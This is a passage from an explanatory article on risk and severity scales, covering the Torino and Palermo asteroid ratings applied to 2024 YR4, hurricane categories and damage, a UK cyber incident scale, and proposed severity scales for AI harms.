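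The same threats usually merit attention on both scales. In the 2002 paper's list of possible impacts, eleven had a Palermo value above −2 and eleven were at Torino Level 1, with eight in both groups. But the scales can rank two threats differently. The asteroid 2002 NT7 once reached a Palermo value of +0.18, above the background risk, while its Torino level was only 1.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4 on both scales

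Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. On 18 February 2025, NASA put its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1 percent, the highest probability the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

The Torino level is easy to find. The probability was above 1 percent and the damage would have been local, so the asteroid was Level 3, the first object ever to receive that rating. The Palermo value takes a few more steps:

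1. NASA estimated a diameter of 55 metres from the asteroid's brightness, which implied an energy of about 7.7 MT.
2. The background rate for impacts of at least 7.7 MT is 0.03 × 7.7^(−0.8), or about 0.0059 a year. That is one every 170 years.
3. The possible impact was 7.84 years away, so the background chance over that time was 0.0059 × 7.84, or about 0.046.
4. The ratio *R* is 0.031 / 0.046, or about 0.67, and its logarithm is −0.17.

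NASA's published Palermo value for 2024 YR4 was −0.18. The *Newsletter March 2025* of ESA's NEO Coordination Centre gives −0.20, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives a peak impact probability of 2.8 percent. Apophis had a similar peak probability in 2004, but it was much larger and reached +1.07 on the Palermo scale, about twelve times the background risk.

The peak Palermo value is less precise than its second decimal place implies. *Final Notification* (2025), from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), gives a diameter of 40 to 90 metres. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so at the same density and speed this range covers about 3 to 34 MT and Palermo values of about −0.5 to +0.3. So nobody could tell at the time whether the threat was above or below the background risk. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous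 near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) later put the diameter at 60.8 metres, which would have raised the peak value to about −0.07.

The background rate is uncertain too. According to the March newsletter, an asteroid of this size can be expected to hit the Earth every few centuries, whereas in January ESA (2025) had estimated every few thousand years. If the true rate is one impact in 3,000 years, the same threat was about twelve times the background risk, and its Palermo value should have been about +1.1. Such an error would shift the values of all asteroids of similar size by about the same amount, so their ranking would not change, but a value of 0 would no longer mean that a threat equals the true background risk.

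The ratings rose for seven weeks and then fell within days.

| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 0.096% | 1 | −1.73 |
| 24 January 2025 | 0.91% | 1 | −0.69 |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | 3 | −0.57 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 3 | −0.18 |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 3 | −0.51 |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1 | −1.23 |
| 23 February 2025 | 0.004% | 0 | −3.08 |

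The jump between 24 and 27 January illustrates the complaint about boundaries. The probability of impact rose by less than a third of a percentage point and the Palermo value by 0.12, but the Torino level went from 1 to 3. Level 2 describes a very unlikely collision, and the chart moves an object of this size straight to Level 3 when the probability of impact reaches 1 percent.

It is normal for an asteroid's impact probability to rise and then collapse. Astronomers start with a wide band of places where the asteroid could be on the date in question, and the Earth takes up a tiny part of it. As new observations narrow the band, the Earth takes up a larger share while it remains inside, so the probability rises. Once the band no longer includes the Earth, the probability falls to almost nothing. The asteroid itself does not change. "Nature already has settled the question," Binzel told Felton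 (2025), in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*, the day after the peak. The ratings changed with what astronomers knew, while the damage an impact would do stayed the same.

Neither scale covered a possible impact on the Moon. The chance of one rose to about 4 percent and stayed there for most of a year. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for the asteroid in old telescope images, notes that debris from such an impact could have been a hazard to the Earth. In February 2026, observations by the Webb space telescope ruled out a lunar impact. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) predicts that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon and excludes any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years.

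### Adding up several possible impacts

One asteroid can have several possible impact dates, each with its own Palermo value. To combine these values, an astronomer converts each one back into its ratio *R*, adds the ratios and takes the logarithm of the total.

Chesley and colleagues list eight possible impacts for the asteroid 2001 VK5, all of which later observations ruled out. The likeliest, in 2011, had a ratio of 0.24 and a Palermo value of −0.62. The next likeliest, in 2014, had a ratio of 0.029 and a value of −1.53. The other six ratios add about 0.03, bringing the total to 0.30. The combined Palermo value is therefore log₁₀ 0.30, or −0.52, slightly higher than the value for 2011 alone. Averaging the eight Palermo values instead gives −2.1, which wrongly implies that the seven other possible impacts reduce the danger.

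The same method works across asteroids. In theory, the ratios for every asteroid and comet, known and unknown, should add up to 1, because together they make up the background risk. The method made little difference for 2024 YR4. The Weather Network's *Impact odds continue to rise for 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) reported that NASA's summary at the peak listed five other possible impacts, all far less likely than the 2032 impact.

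Torino levels cannot be combined in this way to give one level for the whole asteroid. 2001 VK5 had eight possible impacts, two at Level 1 and six at Level 0. Astronomers can report the highest level, but that would still be 1 if the asteroid had twenty possible impacts at Level 1 instead of two.

### Taking the probability back out

Torino and Palermo ratings already include a probability, so a catastrophe model that used either one as its severity axis would count that probability twice. Expected energy illustrates the error. At its peak, asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3.1 percent chance of releasing 7.7 MT, which is an expected energy of 0.24 MT. Mistaking that figure for the severity and multiplying by the probability again would give 0.0074 MT, which is 32 times too low. The error grows as events get rarer. A 1 percent chance of 100 MT and a 0.01 percent chance of 10,000 MT both have an expected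 energy of 1 MT. Counting the probability twice reduces the first to 0.01 MT and the second to 0.0001 MT, so the total nearly omits the larger disaster, which is the kind that catastrophe models mainly exist to measure.

Analysts can still count how often asteroids reach each Torino level. In the 25 years or so up to February 2025, about 63 reached Level 1 or above, which is roughly 2.5 a year, and two reached Level 3 or above, which is one every 12 or 13 years. These figures have the form of exceedance frequencies, and they would help an observatory plan its telescope time. But they measure how often astronomers find a worrying asteroid, and none of the 63 hit the Earth.

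The energy axis can serve as a severity axis once the probability is kept separate. The formula for the background rate is itself an exceedance curve, with energy in place of money:

| Energy of at least | Impacts a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MT | 0.03 | 33 years |
| 10 MT | 0.0048 | 210 years |
| 1,000 MT | 0.00012 | 8,400 years |
| 100,000 MT | 0.000003 | 330,000 years |

The average energy that asteroid impacts release each year depends on the largest impact the analyst allows, as with the power law for the cost of nuclear accidents. The average is about 1.9 MT a year with a limit of a million MT, and about 4.8 MT a year with a limit of 100 million MT.

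Energy measures an impact's intensity, so estimating the harm would still require a model. In January 2025, the possible impact points of 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across South America, the Atlantic, Africa and India to Bangladesh, so the same 7.7 MT could have exploded over open ocean or a crowded city.

Torino's red zone comes closer to a scale of consequences, because all three of its levels assume that a collision is certain and differ only in the damage. CNEOS estimates that local impacts happen between once in 50 years and once in several thousand years, regional ones between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years, and global ones once in 100,000 years or less often. If the first figure in each range is the rate for impacts of at least that size, the exceedance frequencies are about 0.02, 0.0001 and 0.00001 a year. Together they form a complete exceedance curve over three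 tiers, without putting a monetary value on the damage. Astronomers could draw this curve because they had a long record of impacts.

The Palermo scale depends on that record even more heavily. Its background rate comes from a 1994 estimate based largely on the craters of the Moon. AI has no equivalent because researchers cannot observe over long periods how often advanced systems cause disasters, and any rate from the past few years would describe systems that are already out of date. An analyst could instead use the rate of natural disasters with similar death tolls as the background. The result would show how a predicted AI disaster compares with earthquakes and epidemics, but not whether it was unusual for AI.

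As Binzel remarked, nature has already settled whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Its orbit is fixed, and better observations soon reveal where it leads. The chance of an AI disaster depends partly on what developers and governments decide to do next, so more observation alone will not drive it to 0 or 1. An AI scale therefore could not include the assurance, found in Torino's lower levels, that most warnings will soon disappear.

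### Two Torino scales for AI

Two proposals have adapted the Torino scale to AI. Both rate possible future threats, unlike scales for AI harm that has already happened.

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) proposes six colours, from white to purple, for dangers that could kill a large part or all of humanity. Where the probability of a danger is known, its colour stands for a range of probabilities over the next 100 years, and raters can adjust the colour for severity and other factors. Because every rating covers the same length of time, the scale avoids one of the problems with Torino.

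They rated asteroids green, and natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow. Nuclear war, synthetic biology and nanotechnology were orange. AI was red.

Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red based on the effort needed to prevent a catastrophe, rather than on its probability. In their online summary of the paper, they argue that nobody knows the probabilities of the most serious risks, but that experts can still judge how much effort is needed to prevent them. They add that this effort often depends little on the exact probability. This is plausible within limits. A government would want strong safeguards against a danger to everyone alive whether the chance was 5 percent or 20 percent.

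But the colours then have two meanings. Green for asteroids can reflect a measured rate of impacts, while red for AI reflects a judgement about what people should do. Because the AI rating came from that judgement, it cannot serve as evidence that AI needs more prevention, and a modeller cannot convert it into a number of events a year.

A single colour for a whole field is also too coarse for an exceedance curve, which needs separate frequencies for small, medium and large disasters. A reader commenting on the summary pointed out that some global warming over the next century is close to certain, so its colour depends on how severe a version the raters have in mind. The same is true of AI. The scale can still be used as its designers intended, to tell the public and policymakers that some experts consider AI a greater danger than asteroids, without claiming a precise probability.

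The physicist Tommaso Dorigo kept closer to the original in a proposal he wrote on the website Science 2.0 after signing an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. He uses five bands of likelihood, with boundaries at 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and three levels of severity: low for contained effects, medium for major disruption to society, and high for threats to humanity's existence. He combines the two into an index from 0 to 10.

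- High-severity threats get 10 if their probability is above 0.0001 and 9 if it is below.
- Medium-severity threats get 4 to 8, depending on their likelihood.
- Low-severity threats get 0 to 4.

Dorigo applies the scheme to seven threats, including stock-market disruption, loss of trust in news, job losses, autonomous weapons and a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with humanity's. He rates the likelihood of each over several periods, including 10 and 30 years. For military AI, his rating rises from low to medium to high as the period lengthens. He says he prefers to err on the side of caution because so little information is public.

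The index has several flaws. A 10 on the Torino scale means a certain global catastrophe, whereas a 10 on this index can mean a 1 in 5,000 chance of an existential disaster. The index would stay at 10 even if the probability of such a disaster fell from 50 percent to 0.02 percent. The rule for medium severity stops at "high likelihood", so a major disruption with a probability above 50 percent gets no score.

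Dorigo hopes the exercise will direct attention to the threats with the highest product of likelihood and severity, but the index does not rank threats by that product. A medium threat with a 30 percent chance gets 8 at most, while an existential threat with a 0.005 percent chance gets 9. The existential threat has the higher product only if it is more than 6,000 times as severe as the medium one. An existential threat with a one-in-a-billion chance also gets 9, and it would have to be more than 300 million times as severe.

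He calls the likelihoods arbitrary and the severity levels very debatable, and warns that the results cannot justify decisions such as how to allocate resources. He thinks the table is useful because it makes people state their estimates and argue about them.

His inputs are more useful to a modeller than his index. Suppose experts give a medium-severity threat a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 over 10 years. If the risk is steady, a probability *p* over 10 years corresponds to a frequency of −ln(1 − p) / 10, which here gives about 0.001 to 0.011 events a year. An analyst could enter that range in the medium tier of an exceedance curve if the experts had recorded likelihood and severity separately. The estimate would still be a guess, but the analyst would not be counting the probability twice.

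## Hurricane categories, storm damage and a cyber scale built on them

A hurricane's category describes a storm that already exists, so unlike an asteroid's rating, it doesn't include a probability. It depends only on the storm's *maximum sustained wind*, the highest one-minute average wind speed 10 metres above open ground. The table condenses the official US scale, the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*.

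| Category | Sustained wind (mph) | Damage to well-built frame houses | Atlantic storms that reached it, 1979–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | Some damage to roofs, siding and gutters | 52% |
| 2 | 96–110 | Major damage to roofs and siding | 31% |
| 3 | 111–129 | Loss of roof decking and gable ends | 21% |
| 4 | 130–156 | Loss of most of the roof structure and some outer walls | 13% |
| 5 | 157 or more | Total roof failure and collapsed walls in a high percentage of houses | 4% |

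The last column comes from *Surface Pressure a More Skillful Predictor of Normalized Hurricane Damage* (Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) and gives the share of named storms whose winds peaked at or above each category. Multiplying each share by the number of named storms a year would give an exceedance frequency for each category. But the resulting curve would measure only intensity, so a storm that peaks far out at sea would count as much as one that peaks over a city.

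### Why forecasters took storm surge out of the scale

The engineer Herb Saffir presented the scale in 1969 as a guide to wind damage. The meteorologist Robert Simpson then added typical values for central air pressure and for storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. For more than 30 years, the public could tell from a hurricane's category roughly how much wind and water to expect.

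The surge figures were often badly wrong. Surge depends on a storm's size, its forward speed, the angle at which it meets the coast and the depth of the water near the shore. The National Hurricane Center's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2021) compares two storms. Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004 as a Category 4, but its hurricane-force winds extended at most 25 miles from the centre, and its surge peaked at about 7 feet. Hurricane Ike hit Texas in 2008 as a Category 2, with hurricane-force winds up to 125 miles from the centre and a surge of about 20 feet. Jamie Rhome, the Hurricane Center's deputy director, told the television station KHOU 11 that Ike was "the straw that broke the camel's back", according to KCEN, another station.

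In February 2010, the National Weather Service's *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* announced a scale that left out surge, flooding and pressure but kept the same wind ranges. Forecasters had used pressure as a stand-in for wind in the 1970s and 1980s because aircraft did not routinely take accurate wind measurements until 1990. Forecasters now publish estimates of flood depth separately. Many people asked for a second scale just for surge, but the National Hurricane Center declined to create one.

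This change is close to the reform that Smythe wanted for nuclear accidents, with one number for the size of the event and separate measures of its local effects. It made the scale easier to defend scientifically, but it also meant that a storm could be correctly given a low category and still cause a disastrous flood.

### How well wind predicts damage

Hurricane Sandy shows how large the gap between a storm's category and its damage can be. When it reached the US coast in 2012, a few hours after it officially stopped being a tropical storm, its winds were about 75 mph, barely enough for Category 1. But Sandy was enormous, and its surge and the tide together raised the water by more than 14 feet in parts of New York City. Katrina, a Category 3 at landfall in 2005, caused $125 billion in damage and 1,800 deaths, most of them from surge and rain, according to Live Science's *'Now is the time':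 Hurricane category 6 could be introduced*.

Wind still matters a great deal on average. The economist William Nordhaus collected damage figures for 142 hurricanes that had hit the United States, including every one since 1933. In *The Economics of Hurricanes in the United States* (Nordhaus, 2006), he fitted this equation:

ln(cost / GDP) = α + β ln(wind speed) + δ × year

Dividing by GDP corrects for inflation and economic growth, and the *year* term accounts for other gradual changes, such as migration to the coast. The exponent β measures how steeply damage rises with wind speed. Researchers had usually assumed that it was 2 or 3, because the energy of wind rises with about the square of its speed and its power with about the cube. Doubling the wind speed multiplies the damage by 8 if β is 3 and by 256 if β is 8.

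Nordhaus's first estimate was 7.3. Errors in measuring wind tend to flatten the fitted line, so he corrected for them by using each storm's pressure and category to predict its wind speed, which raised the estimate to 9.1. He settled on 8, but the published version, *The Economics of Hurricanes and Implications of Global Warming* (Nordhaus, 2010), gives 9. He attributes the high figure to buildings resisting wind almost completely until some part breaks, and then failing all at once.

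The exact exponent is doubtful. Forecasters derive the category largely from the wind, so it may share the errors it was supposed to correct. Estimates using other measures of a storm's strength ranged from 4.4 to more than 11. Bouwer and Botzen, in *Comment on a paper by W.D. Nordhaus*, point out that the ninth power is considerably higher than other studies find. They repeated the analysis with damage figures that correct more accurately for property growth in the path of storms.

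An exponent of 8 does agree with the National Hurricane Center's rule of thumb that damage rises about fourfold with each category. Applied to the lowest wind speed in each category, it gives these multipliers:

- 8.0 from Category 1 to Category 2
- 3.2 from Category 2 to Category 3
- 3.5 from Category 3 to Category 4
- 4.5 from Category 4 to Category 5

Damage typically rises by a factor of about 4.5 from one category to the next, whereas an exponent of 3 would make that factor only 1.8. The increases are uneven, and damage varies almost as much within a category as between categories. A 156 mph storm would do about 4.3 times as much damage as a 130 mph storm, though both are Category 4.

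### Pressure as an alternative

Klotzbach and colleagues tested whether central pressure predicts damage better than wind. They used 165 US landfalls from 1900 to 2018, with damage adjusted to current prices, wealth and population. For each measure, they calculated a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the stronger of any two storms always did more damage and 0 if strength and damage are unrelated.

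| Landfalls compared | Correlation with wind | Correlation with low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, all landfalls, 1900–2018 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Damage, Texas to Florida only | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Damage, Georgia to Maine only | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Damage, all landfalls, 2007–2018 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Direct deaths, 1988–2018 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Pressure predicts damage better than wind speed does, mainly because it also reflects a storm's size, and large storms push more water ashore. Hurricanes tend to grow as they move north, which may explain why pressure has a large advantage for storms that hit the coast from Georgia to Maine. From Texas to Florida, the advantage is too small to be statistically significant. The figures for 2007 to 2018 come from only 15 storms.

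Pressure is also easier to measure than wind speed. The typical error in a major hurricane's wind speed at landfall is about 11 mph, while some categories are only 15 to 19 mph wide, so a storm near a boundary can easily end up in the wrong category. Klotzbach's team proposed pressure ranges that are four to six times as wide as the typical error in pressure. Under these ranges, Ike moves from Category 2 to 3, Katrina from 3 to 5 and Sandy from 1 to 4.

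Hurricanes classed as "major", Category 3 or above, account for 92 percent of all the damage in the data when pressure sets the category, compared with 81 percent when wind does. Part of that improvement comes from counting more storms as major, 80 instead of 67. But the pressure definition also includes all 25 storms that did at least $20 billion in damage, while the wind definition leaves out Ike, Sandy and Florence.

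Mendelsohn and colleagues found that pressure also predicts damage better than wind does in worldwide data. In a follow-up, Klotzbach and colleagues (2022) found that pressure even outperforms integrated kinetic energy, a measure that combines a storm's size and strength. They proposed that pressure replace wind as the main basis for categories.

Neither measure accounts well for rain. Hurricane Harvey in 2017 did most of its damage through inland flooding, and slow storms generally drop more rain whatever their intensity. Damage also depends on location, which no measurement of the storm itself could include. Nordhaus attributes Katrina's cost to the storm hitting the country's most economically vulnerable region.

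A rank correlation can show that pressure puts storms in roughly the right order of damage, but not how much more the worst ones cost. Klotzbach and colleagues chose it because a few huge losses would have dominated an ordinary correlation. The ten costliest landfalls account for 52 percent of the total damage. Ranking the storms avoids this problem but discards the sizes of those losses, which an insurer most needs to know.

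### Two proposals for a Category 6

Category 5 has no upper limit. Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, consider a hypothetical Category 6 that starts at 192 mph. Of the 197 storms worldwide that reached Category 5 between 1980 and 2021, five exceeded this threshold, all between 2013 and 2021. The strongest was Hurricane Patricia in 2015, with winds of up to 215 mph, according to Eos' *We've already seen category 6 hurricanes*. The other four were in the western Pacific, and no Atlantic storm has exceeded the threshold.

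Five storms are too few to establish a trend. Older records list eight western Pacific storms above the threshold between 1955 and 1966, but Wehner and Kossin argue that the methods of the time overestimated wind speeds, and none of the eight remains above the threshold after correction.

Wehner and Kossin also calculated the highest wind speed that ocean and air temperatures could support on each day since 1979. The chance of conditions that could support a Category 6 storm more than doubled over the period. Climate models also project more of these storms, but the projected numbers vary widely. In one model, the chance of such a storm is 7 percent a year at 2°C of warming. In another, it is already 25 percent in today's climate, which is higher than the observed rate, and it quadruples at about 2°C. Wehner and Kossin warn against taking any of these projections too literally.

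Michael Brennan, the director of the National Hurricane Center, replied that Category 5 already means catastrophic wind damage, so it was unclear why anyone would need another category. He also said the center wanted people to pay attention to each separate danger. In a statement to WPLG for *New study contemplates a climate-fueled Category 6 future* (2024), he attributed about 90 percent of US deaths from tropical cyclones to water. Wehner and Kossin's paper cites an earlier count in which storm surge caused 49 percent of deaths, flooding from rain caused 27 percent and wind directly caused 8 percent.

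There was less disagreement than the headlines implied. The paper does not propose changing the scale, only raising awareness that the risk from extreme wind is growing. In *A Category 6 hurricane* (Ebbs, Gewecke and Jacobo, 2024), Wehner called Brennan's response "completely appropriate" and said the choice of threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Other experts worried that a sixth category would make people less willing to evacuate for a Category 4 or 5.

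The original reason for giving Category 5 no upper limit was that its wind, surge and rain would together destroy any structure. That is a good reason to stop at 5 in a public warning, though it became weaker when the scale stopped covering water. It does not apply to a catastrophe model, because a stronger storm may flatten buildings that a weaker one would leave standing. A count of Category 5 storms would treat a 157 mph storm and a 192 mph storm as the same, though the second would do five times as much damage if Nordhaus's eighth-power rule still held at such speeds.

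Collins and other researchers have proposed a different Category 6 that accounts for water. Their Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale scores wind, surge and rain from 1 to 5 each. The overall category is at least as high as the highest score. Two equal scores of 3 or more raise it by one, so a storm with 3 for wind, 3 for rain and 2 for surge is a Category 4. A storm is a Category 6 if it has two scores of 5, or one 5 and two 4s. Florence was a Category 1 by wind in 2018, but its scores of 4 for surge and 5 for rain make it a Category 5 overall, according to one of the scale's designers in Gizmodo's *Giz Asks*.

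INES also takes the highest of several scores, but discards the rest. The rule for equal scores keeps some of that information by assuming that two dangers at level 3 are about as bad as one at level 4. Ranking each danger separately cannot show whether that is true.

Collins and colleagues tested the scale on 4,000 residents of the Gulf and East coasts, who read forecasts of ten fictitious hurricanes. Half the residents saw the official categories and half saw the new ones. Those who saw the new ones were more likely to identify the main danger correctly and to say they would evacuate because of water. This is good evidence that the new categories communicate better, though the study measured intentions to evacuate rather than actual evacuations. But surge and rain can vary greatly between neighbouring towns, so a single number may confuse people. According to KPRC's *An enhanced hurricane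 scale* (2026), the US government's weather agency is not considering the change.

### Contracts that pay on intensity

Insurers do not need the category, because their models simulate conditions at each building. A storm's winds usually weaken soon after it reaches land. Hurricane Wilma came ashore in southwest Florida in 2005 as a Category 3, but most communities in the Miami area experienced only Category 1 or 2 winds. As Klotzbach and colleagues explain, the models can also include the duration of the wind, surge and flooding, which the category leaves out.

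Some insurance contracts depend only on a storm's intensity. A *catastrophe bond* transfers risk from an insurer or government to investors, who lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Some of these bonds pay out when a hurricane reaches a set pressure or wind speed, regardless of the damage it does. Investors have to estimate how often that will happen, but not what the damage will cost.

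The World Bank issued a bond of this kind for Jamaica in 2024. It pays up to $150 million if a hurricane's central pressure is low enough within defined areas around the island. In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica and did considerable damage but did not meet the conditions, so the bond paid nothing. In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa struck the island as a Category 5 with winds of about 185 mph, and the bond paid in full.

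The government could collect the money without waiting for anyone to add up the losses. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank later estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, so the payout covered less than 2 percent of it. Insurers call the mismatch between payout and loss *basis risk*, and Jamaica experienced it in both storms. The bond uses pressure instead of the Saffir–Simpson category, but a contract could use a category the same way if both sides trusted whoever assigned it.

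### A cyber scale with money inside its tiers

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit founded by the insurance industry, has used the hurricane scale's five-category format to rate cyberattacks and computer outages since February 2025. It assigns a category based on the estimated financial loss to the UK and the share of the country's organisations affected. It generally rates only events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect several organisations.

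In April 2025, hackers disrupted two large retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. The centre rated the attacks as a single Category 2 event, with an estimated total cost of £270 million to £440 million. Later that year, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks. The centre rated it Category 3, estimating that it cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers.

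Unlike hurricane categories, these categories measure consequences, so they belong on a loss axis. But the centre has to estimate the loss before it can assign a category, and a modeller who has that estimate would do better to use it directly. The estimates show that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost four to seven times as much as the attacks on the retailers, while the categories show only that it was worse. The categories are easy to communicate, however, and do not require a precise figure. The retail attacks have a single rating even though the highest estimate of their cost is about 60 percent above the lowest.

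Combining financial loss with the number of organisations affected also makes the category harder to interpret. Two events with the same loss can be in different categories if one affects far more organisations, so a category does not correspond to a fixed range of losses.

The frequency of each tier also depends on how the centre defines an event. It treated the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event because they happened close together, used similar methods and were claimed by the same group. Counting them separately would have given two smaller events. Anyone counting AI incidents would face the same choice when one faulty model causes failures at many companies.

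The centre's method could work for AI failures that mainly cost money, such as an outage at a provider that thousands of firms depend on. It does not adequately measure harms without an agreed price, such as deaths and political damage, because they affect the category only through their financial cost. An attack on hospitals that killed dozens of patients could rank below one that stopped a car factory.

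## The severity scales already written for AI

Two severity scales written for AI define their levels separately for each kind of harm, which the Cyber Monitoring Centre's categories do not. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a five-level scale to rate AI incidents that have already happened. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation, wrote a six-level scale for hypothetical scenarios. Both scales measure consequences, so either could in principle replace money on the loss axis.

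### Ten types of harm on five levels

MIT's scale grew out of a list of harms in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). They drew up the list at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), using the centre's experience of annotating about 100 AI incidents. They separated *tangible* harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from *intangible* harm, such as a loss of privacy or trust. People agree far more readily on whether a tangible harm happened than on whether an intangible one did. The list had no severity levels, which they left to a later version.

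*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added severity levels. Mylius wanted numerical criteria for a tool that uses a language model to read AI incident reports and rate the harm in each one. MIT FutureTech, a research group, publishes a full set of anchors based on his work and CSET's. The table condenses these anchors.

| Type of harm | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
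|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | At most minor injuries | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 1 to 99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | At most brief, local disruption | Moderate to significant local disruption | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | Regional to national collapse | Continental to global collapse |
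| Property damage | Under $10,000 | $10,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Direct financial loss | Under $10,000 | $10,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Environment | At most minor, reversible damage | Damage that is at least partly reversible | Long-term or ecosystem-level damage | Ecosystem collapse or irreversible habitat damage | Continental devastation to global collapse |
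| Toxic or malicious content | At most moderately offensive | Highly offensive content, or misinformation affecting thousands | Harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands | Large coordinated attacks to mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |
| Differential treatment | At most noticeable bias | Clear to systemic discrimination | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systemic oppression to near-apartheid | Systemic oppression worldwide |
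| Human and civil rights | At most limited restrictions | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Abolition of all rights, up to a global catastrophe |
| Democratic norms | At most minor violations | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
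| Privacy | At most a contained breach of basic data | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Over 1 million people, up to society-wide loss of privacy | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the scale to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The tracker has added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, bringing its types of harm to 13. It rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many incidents, such as lost jobs.

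The ten-type version was also used in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to reach each level. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level, as raters of nuclear accidents do with the three INES criteria.

### Wide tiers and a missing band

Level 4 for physical harm ends at 1 million deaths and presumably starts at 100, since Level 3 stops at 99. The largest death toll in Level 4 is therefore 10,000 times the smallest, while the largest financial loss is only 100 times the smallest. A train crash that kills 150 people and a war that kills 900,000 are both Level 4. One event with a Level 4 death toll every ten years could mean an average of anything from 10 to 100,000 deaths a year.

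A smaller problem is that Level 3 covers 1 to 99 "casualties", a word that usually includes the injured. Here it probably means deaths, because Level 2 already covers severe injuries without deaths. But a rater who used the usual meaning would put a crash with 80 serious injuries and no deaths in Level 3 instead of Level 2.

The dollar bands leave a gap between Level 4, which stops at $10 billion, and Level 5, which starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. On the curve that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette fitted to the costs of nuclear accidents, 72 percent of accidents costing at least $10 billion would fall in this gap. Their 2015 paper's figure for Chernobyl, around $30 billion, is also in it. The rights anchors have a gap too, between thousands of people at Level 3 and hundreds of thousands at Level 4.

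Four of the ten types of harm have no numbers at any level: infrastructure, the environment, differential treatment and democratic norms. A rater has to decide when "systemic" discrimination (Level 2) becomes "widespread" (Level 3). Election interference is Level 2, apparently whether or not it changes who wins. But many people would consider AI-generated misinformation that changed the winner worse than most of the harms in Level 3. Mylius found that his tool and human raters differed more often on types of harm whose levels depend on wording.

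Adding numerical limits would make raters agree more, but it wouldn't necessarily make the ratings better. Privacy has clear limits at Levels 2 and 3, which make a leak of 900 people's psychiatric records Level 2 and a leak of 2 million names and addresses at least Level 4. The number of people affected is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how badly each of them suffers.

The scale has no row for some harms. Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts about harm to AI systems themselves, in case such systems have interests, and told them to adapt the human-rights anchors. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a judgement about how much the risk mattered.

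### Six levels built from Fibonacci numbers

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) wrote the six-level scale in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* as part of a method for assessing an AI system before it does damage. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. In the AI version, assessors write scenarios in which a system causes harm, then give each a *Harm Severity Level* and a separate likelihood. Keeping the likelihood separate avoids the main problem with the Torino scale and its AI imitations. The method is still young, and the spreadsheet that implements it came out in October 2024 as an early test version, according to the project's website, PRA for AI.

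The table condenses the scale as printed. The numbers are lower limits.

| Type of harm | 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 2 Tragic | 3 Severe | 4 Devastating | 5 Extreme | 6 Globally catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
| Dollar-equivalent damage | $10 million | $200 million | $7 billion | $40 billion | $35 trillion | $400 trillion |
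| People out of work for a year or more | 300 | 6,000 | 200,000 | 12 million | 15,000 | Most people cannot earn a living |
| Geopolitics | Dispute with small trade sanctions | Border skirmishes | Limited regional war | Major powers clash in a strategic region | Large-scale invasion or conventional war | Nuclear war between major powers |
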